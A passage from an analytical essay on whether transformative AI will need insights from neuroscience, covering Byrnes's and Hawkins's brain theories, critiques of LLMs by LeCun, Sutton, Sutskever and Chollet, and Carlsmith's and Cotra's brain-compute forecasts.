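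Genes can't easily connect such rules to anything the animal learns. Mice run from an expanding dark patch overhead, which usually means a bird. Their visual cortex may well learn to recognise such patches, but experience determines which neurons do so, so genes cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the running circuit. Mice instead detect the patches with a second, innate visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem. This works for dark patches, but no innate detector will respond to a learned cue such as the word "spider".

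Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from the cortex and learns to anticipate one signal of the steering subsystem, such as a flinch, tears or the taste of salt. Marblestone uses fear of spiders to explain how they work:

1. Something small and dark skitters towards a child. The superior colliculus detects it and the child flinches. The steering subsystem treats the flinch as bad.
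2. The cortex, which is learning to predict what the child sees and hears, develops neurons that become active for spiders of every kind: live ones, drawings and the word itself.
3. A predictor, perhaps in the amygdala, learns which cortical neurons were active just before each flinch. Connections from the spider neurons grow stronger.
4. Years later a friend says, "There's a spider on your back." The superior colliculus detects nothing. But the words activate the spider neurons, the predictor signals a coming flinch, and the steering subsystem sets off the fear.

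A toy example with invented numbers shows how the predictor picks out the right concept. Its output is the sum of the weights of all active concepts, which start at zero. After each event, every active weight changes by half the error, which is the actual flinch (1 or 0) minus the prediction. A spider in the kitchen causes a flinch, so "spider" and "kitchen" both rise to 0.5. The next day the kitchen has no spider and there is no flinch. The prediction was 0.5, so "kitchen" falls to 0.25. A spider in the bedroom then raises "spider" to 0.75 and "bedroom" to 0.25. When the friend's words activate "spider" in an office, the predictor outputs 0.75, although it was never trained on offices or sentences. The cortex does the generalising, and the predictor only attaches the cortex's concept to an old response.

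In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes builds a theory of decisions from many such predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat sweets. The predictors turn it into a "scorecard" of expected tastes, pains and emotions. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about hunger or injury and rates the thought good or bad. A good thought persists and can start to control behaviour, while a bad one is replaced by another. This would let a fixed set of genetic rules evaluate a plan that no ancestor had.

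An experiment with rats suggests that the brain predicts more than overall reward. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it before tasting anything, even though a single learned estimate of reward would still have been negative. According to Byrnes, a separate predictor signalled that salt was coming, and the steering subsystem, which had detected the shortage, overrode the negative estimate.

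Anatomical evidence also supports the theory. According to Asterisk, a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Genes that wire up specific reflexes probably need many distinct cell types, whereas a learning circuit can repeat a few. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to its own compartment of a learning centre, roughly as the theory predicts. But a count of cell types doesn't show what the circuits compute. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes presents it as his own belief, not as the consensus of neuroscientists.

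The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is also disputed. One argument for it is that the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells seem to mix their inputs partly at random, so later cells could use their output only by learning. Genetically identical flies also have different wiring in the corresponding part of the brain. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in lecture slides that the brain comes "mostly prepackaged". Humans have an area specialised for faces and language areas in typical places, and laboratory animals learn well mainly when the task resembles something they do by instinct. Zador also looks to the brain for better AI, but expects to find innate structure that makes learning easier. Byrnes can explain some of the same facts by where each area's inputs arrive, but not all of them if useful content is present before any learning.

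### Cortex or steering?

Marblestone accepts most of Byrnes's account of the brain, but the two place AI's missing ingredient in different parts of it. Byrnes thinks the cortex is the source of human intelligence and that few innate drives are essential to that intelligence. He suggests that the essential ones are curiosity and some pull towards human speech and activity, and thinks both could be easy to program. He points out that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and high-functioning sociopaths have very different social instincts, yet are all generally intelligent. He is interested in the rest of the steering subsystem mainly because it might show how to give an AI humane motives.

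Comparisons between species give Byrnes some support. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain's volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Flexible behaviour seems to need a large learning subsystem. The comparisons are inconclusive, though, because a large learning subsystem might justify the energy it uses only in an animal whose instincts lead it to learn useful things. Marblestone leans towards that explanation of human evolution, in which a mouse's cortex already had much of the potential and new social instincts made a larger cortex worthwhile.

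### Hawkins's thousand brains

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins makes a more specific proposal, that each of the cortex's roughly 150,000 columns learns complete models of objects. A column is a small patch that runs through the whole thickness of the cortical sheet. It learns a model by recording what it senses at each location in a reference frame, a kind of map attached to the object. On the usual account, by contrast, the cortex recognises objects in stages. Early areas detect edges, later ones combine edges into shapes, and only the last represent whole objects.

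When a person reaches into a dark cupboard and touches a cup with one finger, the column for that fingertip might detect a curved edge, which fits a cup, a bowl or a jar. As the finger moves, the column updates the finger's position on each possible object and rules out those that don't match. A single grasp with five fingers can be enough, because the five columns are connected and can settle on the object that fits what all of them detect. Columns for vision contribute in the same way. Hawkins extends the scheme to abstract subjects, treating thought about mathematics or politics as movement through a reference frame. An LLM, by contrast, learns from text without such movement.

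The idea comes from grid cells, neurons in an older part of the cortex that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves about and so track its position. Hawkins and colleagues predicted in 2019 that cells of this kind exist throughout the cortex. They also proposed that "displacement cells", which nobody had observed, relate one object's map to another's. Brain scans have found grid-like signals in the human frontal cortex, but these don't come close to showing that every column contains maps of objects. Hawkins's project has built a system called Monty on these principles. Its main published tests involve recognising 77 household objects in simulation, so they provide little evidence about whether the approach can do economically important work.

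Hawkins also holds that the cortex has no goals of its own and that goals come from what he calls the old brain. Byrnes agrees but complains that Hawkins hardly considers how to build that part. An AI made of cortical columns would still need a source of goals, so the theory could be correct but not sufficient.

The three proposals might fit together, with columns that predict any input from any other while evolved rewards direct their learning. In that case, AI might need several discoveries rather than one. If the proposals are rivals, at least two are wrong. Either way, having three well-argued theories does not make it three times as likely that one of them will lead to transformative AI.

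### The existence-proof argument

Byrnes has a general argument that there is something to find, which doesn't depend on the details of his theory:

1. Humans can do things that LLMs cannot do and never will.
2. The design of the human brain fits in a small genome.
3. The cortex, which does most of the intellectual work, is largely one learning circuit repeated many times.
4. So there is a compact learning algorithm, more powerful than any in AI, that nobody has yet discovered.

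He expects it to need very little compute and to arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come earlier or later.

**Humans do what LLMs cannot.** Byrnes's example, in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Almost no individual could do that either, but groups of people do, and humanity as a whole invented language and science from nothing. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language when nobody had given them one. Byrnes argues that billions of today's LLMs, given thousands of years, could not invent language unless their training data already contained it.

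The argument works only if the gap is permanent, which Byrnes states as a belief more than he argues for it. He has also changed his wording. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he had been wrong to say LLMs would "plateau", since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He admitted that LLMs have become more powerful than he would have guessed earlier, if pressed. He now says that in some ways they will never equal the brain, above all on novel tasks far from anything in their training data.

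The new version is harder to refute, because a plateau would have shown up in a trend, but a limit on "some dimensions" can't be tested until somebody names the dimension. If the limit is novelty alone, the Navier–Stokes proof counts against it, because no human had proved that theorem. Byrnes could reply that the training data contain a great deal of related mathematics. A narrower limit, on long projects in unfamiliar areas, fits Hong's finding that no model met an employer's standard. But that finding is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the share of multi-hour research tasks that agents at OpenAI finish unaided has doubled in seven months.

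**The design fits in a small genome.** The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which at two bits each comes to 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte for each letter.) A brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, and identifying one of its 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits. A list of which neuron each synapse connects to would therefore take up about 450 terabytes, 600,000 times the size of the genome. Genes can supply rules for growth and learning, but not such a list.

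The genome contains no map of the brain. Romain Brette agrees with this in *The Brain, in Theory*, but he objects to describing evolution as a programmer who sets synaptic weights. His objection also applies to reading the genome as the brain's source code, since genes have their effects only inside a living cell and a developing body.

A bigger problem is that the genome is small compared with a trained network's weights, but not compared with the code that trains the network, which is the right comparison for a learning algorithm. Storing 200 billion weights at two bytes each takes 400 gigabytes, while the training code is far shorter. If only 1% of the genome described how the brain learns, that would still be 7.5 megabytes, as much as 150,000 lines of code. The true share is unknown. Marblestone doesn't know it either, and notes that much of the genome serves to keep cells alive, which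 yeast also has to do. The size of the genome also doesn't favour the cortex as the place to look, since, as Patel observed, a thousand one-line reward functions would fit just as easily.

**The cortex is largely one learning circuit.** The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed this in 1978, and an experiment on ferrets supports the idea because it suggests that the same tissue can learn very different things. Mriganka Sur's group rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally feeds the auditory cortex. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as visual neurons do, and by 2000 the group had shown that the animals responded to light through this pathway as something seen.

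The cortex isn't perfectly uniform. Most of it has six layers, but some parts have three, and Matthew Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas in 2016. Byrnes compares such differences to the settings of a single algorithm. He notes that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated programs. He acknowledges that opinions differ, but doesn't think his case requires strict uniformity. The differences must still be minor or easy to copy, and nobody will know whether they are until someone works out what one patch of cortex computes.

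Even if the argument so far is right, it doesn't follow that the brain's compact algorithm is undiscovered. The transformer, too, is a fairly simple circuit that engineers repeat many times, and the same basic design learns text, images, music and robot control. The cortex may do the same kind of thing with better data, better rewards and more efficient hardware. Marblestone thinks the brain may use rough versions of AI's standard training algorithm, and notes that networks trained on photographs predict activity in the visual cortex about as well as anything neuroscientists have devised. Antikythera's *Ourselves* mentions evidence of learning rules in the brain that resemble that algorithm, and a theorem that large enough networks of simple units can approximate networks of complex neurons.

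Despite these similarities, the cortex and AI could differ in an important way. The theorem doesn't limit how large the simple network has to be, and two systems can represent images alike but learn from experience at very different rates. People's greater sample efficiency is the best reason to think the cortex has a learning method that AI lacks. But either a better algorithm or a better curriculum could explain that efficiency, and Byrnes and Marblestone disagree about which one does.

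"Compact" is also doubtful, since brains look much more complicated than LLMs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) stresses the brain's "astounding cellular diversity" and presents it as a possible source of better AI. Byrnes answers that most of this complexity is either learned content, which the algorithm produces by itself, or innate machinery that intelligence doesn't require. For example, some people have no cerebellum and still hold down jobs. Marblestone likewise suspects that much of the chemistry in a neuron only changes a weight, which a computer does in one line of code. He knows of exceptions, such as cerebellar cells that seem to store a time delay inside the cell body.

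Evolution gives another reason to expect many parts. It works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless, so the brain's algorithm probably built up from many innovations. One of them could still account for most of the benefit. But if the benefit is spread over dozens, researchers might add them to LLMs one by one, and that would look much more like engineering than like a single discovery.

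Finally, the argument doesn't show that anyone has to study brains to find the algorithm. Byrnes describes a future in which somebody will "reverse engineer or reinvent" what the brain does, and a reinvention would not count as a biological insight. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to think existing methods may fall short. It makes brain research more likely to find the algorithm first only to the extent that the algorithm is easier to find by studying brains than by working at a computer.

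## The view that a new idea is needed but not from the brain

Some of the best-known critics of LLMs are looking for the missing algorithm through computer science rather than by studying the brain. They include Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, and François Chollet, who designed a widely used test of abstract reasoning. Like Sutton, they doubt that scaling present methods will produce a machine that learns as well as a person. All four have founded companies, each looking for something different.

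### Predicting without the details

LeCun thinks AI lacks a usable model of the physical world. He often compares the amount of data in text with the amount children get from sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, which makes 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as the text that trains a large LLM. By this count, children learn from a different kind of data than LLMs do, but not from less of it. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since most of those bytes repeat one another, and children born blind grow up just as intelligent.

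In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) objects to the obvious remedy, training a network to predict video as LLMs predict text. He argues that such a network has to predict every detail, and that token-based models "simply do not work" on noisy, continuous data. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 numbers describe a video frame, each with a variance of 1. One is the position of a car, and the other 999 describe leaves that flutter at random. A network that has learned nothing has an expected squared error of 1,000. One that predicts the car perfectly has an error of 999, so learning the only useful fact in the scene reduces the error by 0.1%.

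LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns each frame into a shorter list of numbers, its representation. A predictor *P* then takes the representation of the present frame *x* and an action *a*, and tries to predict the representation of the next frame *y*:

loss = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The encoder can omit the leaves, which allows the error to fall to zero, but it can also omit the car. If *E* gives the same output for every frame, the predictions are perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. One remedy is to take the target *E*(*y*) from a second encoder that is slowly updated to match the first. Another is to add a term to the loss that penalises representations for being too similar to one another.

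A trained JEPA can plan by encoding a picture of the goal, testing sequences of actions in its predictor, carrying out the first step of the sequence that ends nearest the goal, and then planning again. Meta's V-JEPA 2 did this in June 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings with 65% to 80% success. LeCun has left Meta to found AMI in Paris, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls JEPAs "notoriously fragile" to build and suggests that his team's LeWorldModel may change that. LeWorldModel has about 15 million weights, needs only one term in the loss to prevent collapse, and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours.

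So the design works on short tasks with robot arms and in simple simulations. The claim that generative models can't do the same is harder to defend. Video generators now produce convincing water and foliage, and the Google DeepMind model that sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz belongs to Google's Gemini family, which grew out of language models.

### Learning from consequences

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton argues that LLMs learn what people say rather than what happens. He says that an LLM in use has no ground truth, because nothing in the conversation defines the right thing to say, and that a surprising reply doesn't change the network. He wants an agent that learns throughout its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. It needs a policy for choosing actions, a sense of its current situation, a model of what its actions lead to, and a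 value function, which estimates future reward.

The value function lets an agent learn long before the final result. After each step, the agent calculates

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *V*(*s*) is the estimate before the step, *V*(*s*′) the estimate after it, *r* any reward received and *γ* a discount on later rewards. Suppose a chess player has an estimated 0.5 chance of winning, captures a queen and now has 0.8. There is no reward until the game ends, but with *γ* = 1 the step already has a *δ* of 0.3, which reinforces the capture. Sutton thinks the same process lets a founder work for ten years towards selling a company.

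Patel objected that reinforcement learning already gives LLMs goals, such as solving olympiad problems. Sutton replied that mathematics only requires working out the consequences of known rules, whereas an agent in the physical world has to discover what its actions do. Agents that practise on real software also discover what their actions do, so his reply doesn't apply to everything AI companies now train. His better argument is that the world is too big to teach in advance. No developer can foresee the habits of every client and office. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, gives Sequoia Capital the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Human experts would have to work out what training data the drone needs, unless it could learn from its own flights.

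Developers can't just keep training a model as it is used, because an update from one example damages knowledge stored in the same weights. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids this by pooling data from many users and updating its model in batches. This is a kind of continual learning, but no user can teach the model something just for themselves. Sutton would give every weight its own learned step size, so that weights holding settled knowledge barely change. He would also use continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones.

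The evidence so far supports only part of this proposed solution. In the 2024 *Nature* paper that presented continual backprop, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a long series of image tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Continual backprop prevented this decline, but the experiment measured how well a network learned each new task, not how well it remembered the old ones. Nobody has yet shown that the full method stops a large model from forgetting, and Javed says that developers would have to train such a model from scratch. Oak Lab is also new; The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reported its launch in July 2026.

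### Generalising from less

Sutskever thinks today's models fall short at generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He says the second will probably have the better career, and that today's models resemble the first.

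Sutskever argues that people's advantage lies in how they learn. Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so inborn knowledge could explain why people pick up those skills so fast. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently and reliably, and neither existed until recently. He infers that people may "have just better machine learning, period". The inference is reasonable but not secure, because mathematics may reuse older abilities for handling space, quantity and language, and evolved rewards of the kind Marblestone describes could speed up learning in subjects too new for evolution to have prepared people for.

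Sutskever won't say what the better method is, because AI companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said this three months before the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, so some of his evidence for a stall is out of date.

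His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had no product and had given no public demonstration after two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). In July NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership that will increase SSI's compute tenfold, so a company founded on research still wants scale as well. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports rumours of a model whose weights change as it reads, but such rumours are almost useless for forecasting.

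### Searching for programs

Chollet thinks LLMs have stored a huge number of patterns but are poor at assembling a new procedure for a new problem. Each puzzle in his test, ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Ndea, the company he founded with Mike Knoop in 2025, works on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples.

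The obstacle is the number of possible programs. With 100 building blocks, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, programs of ten steps. Chollet would use a neural network to guide the search. If it narrowed the choice to three plausible blocks at each step, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs would remain. The network provides something like intuition, and running each program on the examples tests its guesses.

Results on Chollet's test support his diagnosis of what LLMs lack better than his view that a new kind of system is needed. Models that only predicted text did badly on the first version. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it, and 87.5% with far more compute. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and guessed that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. If so, reinforcement learning had given an LLM some of the search he thought it lacked. In early 2026,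 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 80% on the harder second version. The third version consists of small games without instructions, and leading models scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026. Because scores rose so much on the first two versions, a low score at launch is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

### What they take from biology

All four treat people as proof that better learning is possible, and Sutskever says so explicitly. Oak Lab also takes its power target from the brain. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that the lab hopes to run an agent on 20 watts, roughly what a brain uses. Javed concedes that just storing the trillion weights they have in mind would take more than that today. Sutton answers that computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a version that used 2,000 watts now would be on course to reach 20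 watts in that time.

People who hold this view also use analogies, mostly with behaviour. Sutton points out that no animal receives examples of how its muscles should move, and thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But he calls animals an inspiration, not a constraint, and anyone could make his observations without examining a brain. Chollet's puzzles require no prior knowledge beyond the kind that psychologists attribute to infants, such as a sense of objects and number. LeCun's 2022 plan for an intelligent agent includes a fixed module for basic drives, which he likened to the amygdala. The module has much in common with Byrnes's steering subsystem, and Marblestone told Patel that many of his own ideas about the cortex are "extremely similar" to LeCun's.

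Mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience are rarer. Barlow Twins, one of the methods LeCun lists for preventing collapse, is named after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons remove redundancy from their signals. Barlow had taken the concept of redundancy from information theory, so the concept originally came from engineering.

Sutskever is the hardest to classify. He told Patel that he looks for "correct inspiration from the brain", and his main example was the artificial neuron. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that he said in July 2026 that SSI's research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". A success at SSI would count as a biological insight if the principle behind it came from brain research, but not if Sutskever had only reflected on how quickly people learn. Nothing SSI has made public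 shows which he is doing.

### Aircraft and birds

LeCun has illustrated his attitude to biology in lectures with the story of Clément Ader, a French engineer who modelled a steam-powered aeroplane on a bat. In 1890 it rose about 20 centimetres and travelled some 50 metres, but Ader couldn't control it and the design never led to a practical aeroplane. LeCun concludes that aviation needed an understanding of aerodynamics more than imitation of animals, and that AI should look for its own equivalent of aerodynamics.

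The comparison with flight refutes one argument, that a machine must work like a brain because only brains have general intelligence. Every animal that can keep itself in the air under its own power does so by flapping, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings, propellers and a petrol engine.

But aircraft designers did learn from birds. Otto Lilienthal studied storks, measured the lift of curved wings and published his results in 1889. The Wrights started from his figures, then made better measurements in a wind tunnel. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers steered their aircraft by twisting its wings. Orville later played down the influence of birds, comparing learning flight from them to learning a trick from a magician, because people notice how it works only once they know what to look for. If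 he was right, the brothers may have recognised wing twisting in birds only after they had thought of it themselves. Engineers continued to borrow from birds after the first aircraft flew. In 2021 a team at Stanford gave a drone legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's so that it could land on branches.

The comparison also fails because the Wrights knew they needed lift, low drag and control, and could measure all three. AI researchers can run experiments quickly, but have no agreed theory of what makes a system learn well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Poggio Lab at MIT that AI is where steam power was before physicists understood heat. But steam engines ran for more than a century without that theory.

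### From a shortfall to a remedy

Someone persuaded by LeCun or Sutton should raise their probability that existing methods fall short. Suppose they raise it from 30% to 60%, but still see a 20% chance that brain research would supply the remedy first if those methods do fall short. Their probability of a biological insight then rises from 6% to 12%, and their probability of a shortfall that brain research does not fix first rises from 24% to 48%. Both double, so the second is still four times the first. Doubt about scaling therefore makes a biological insight more likely, but it does the same for every other remedy.

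To change the 20%, a forecaster needs evidence about where remedies come from. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests that if scaling stalled, the leading companies would try the proposals they already had. Most of those would come from machine learning, and researchers can test them as soon as they have the code, whereas an idea from the cortex has to be turned into code first. This favours the remedies in this section over those of Marblestone, Byrnes and Hawkins, at least when companies are racing to find one.

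Experience also gives reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a particular ingredient is needed. Agüera y Arcas recalls that he and almost everyone he knew expected general intelligence to need some special structure, but the transformer had none. He still thinks that longer inputs have not given LLMs a real long-term memory, and that a better understanding of brains would help.

The case for looking at brains is strongest for memory. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks in 1989, and machine-learning researchers still have not solved it, although every mammal learns throughout its life. Such a long failure is some evidence that the answer is hard to find through machine-learning research alone. But neuroscientists have had just as long, with working brains to study, and they have not explained lifelong learning well enough for an engineer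 to copy it.

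## Forecasts that measure or copy the brain without explaining it

Neuroscientists can't yet explain how a mammal keeps learning throughout its life, but two ways of forecasting AI from the brain don't need an explanation. One is to estimate how much computation a brain does and when developers will be able to afford that much. The other is to expect engineers to copy a whole brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and run the copy.

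### The brain's computing power

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough for any cognitive task the brain does. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the requirement.

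The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on his preferred figures a spike reaches each of them between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second. The simplest model of what a spike does to the next neuron takes one FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 for complications, so the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He expects hormones and similar signals to add little, because they are slower and less precise than spikes. He is less sure how much computation the brain needs for learning.

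Carlsmith's next method starts from a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do. One image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because the network is worse than a person. He then assumes that recognising pictures takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. On these assumptions, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up". Similar estimates from network models of the retina range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

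Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, enough for about 10²¹ simple eight-bit operations. The limit isn't strict, because a brain could compute with operations that don't erase bits. Other estimates compare how fast brains and computers move information. They range from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, but Carlsmith did not check them.

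The agreement between the methods is less impressive than the central figure suggests, because each estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith also warns in the full study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. The 10¹⁵ figure is not a minimum either. He compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge but not whether a better builder could use fewer.

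A single data-centre chip now performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, hardware already on sale can do arithmetic fast enough to run something as capable as a brain. Memory and the speed of moving data, which he left out of the estimate, could still be obstacles.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Training a system takes far more compute than running it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, turned the estimate into a forecast by asking how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. She could not answer the first question directly, so she used several biological quantities as stand-ins, or anchors. Epoch AI's guide to her draft report explains the logic of each.

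The lifetime anchor counts the calculation that one brain does while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, because engineers' first products are usually much less efficient than nature's. She also ruled out the lowest values, since developers had already used about 10²³ FLOP to train a system that played a video game and the economy had not changed. The resulting median was about 10²⁸ FLOP.

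She gave most of the weight to her neural-network anchors. They assume a model that does roughly as much calculation per second as a brain and has as many parameters as a present-day network doing that much calculation would have. Scaling laws then give the number of training examples. The last input is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company.

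Training compute depends heavily on the horizon, the length of experience each example covers. Suppose a model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's figure, and needs 22 trillion examples, about Cotra's median. Training takes 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second and 1.9 × 10³⁴ FLOP if each lasts a day.

In the genome anchor, the model has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, but each training example lasts years. The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

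| Anchor | Median training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. In her model, the chance of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

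Two years later, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she explains that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities.

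Cotra had expected long horizons to matter mainly because she thought a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that developers could achieve this with little training compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. If she is right, AI could remain less sample-efficient than the brain without delaying transformative AI.

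### Why the date came out too late

Most forecasters now consider 2052 too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of growth in effective compute, the product of real compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but John Crox, using later data from Epoch AI, put the growth at 10.7-fold. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates.

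Such an error adds up over many orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes 22 years to grow by a factor of 10¹², but at 10.7-fold it takes 12. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.) With the newer estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would take nine years.

Cotra took her rate mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow test than for transformative work. But efficiency has improved faster at the frontier than on the old, easy task. She had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

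Alexander is otherwise impressed. The forecast correctly predicted the boom in data centres, and with Crox's corrected inputs, Tom Davidson's later version of the model predicts AGI in 2030. But Alexander judges that date by how well it fits what informed people now believe. Because AGI has not arrived, nobody knows how much compute it takes, and the anchors remain untested. The retrospective supports Cotra's method of extrapolating compute much more than her use of biology to estimate how much AGI needs.

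Critics of Alexander's account reply that progress since 2024 has owed a great deal to reasoning models, which spend more compute while answering, and that GPT-5 probably took only a few times more training compute than GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times more than the last. On this reading, the field changed course in a way that a model of training compute could not capture. Alexander thinks the change is too small to count as a new paradigm, and the other inputs explain the missed date well enough without it.

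Alexander notes that Cotra's extreme anchors nearly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the result. The critics' other reply is that a sensible-looking average is no reason to trust the method that produced the anchors, when one depends on the nervous systems of worms and comes out 13 orders of magnitude above another. This seems right, because averaging reduces random errors in estimates of the same quantity, but Cotra's anchors rest on incompatible ideas about what that quantity is.

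In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) reported that the software engineering predictions she made in January for all of 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

### Can biology set a date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the approach altogether. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a given state of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first, and they can't use the brain to graph the other two because it shows only what evolution needed.

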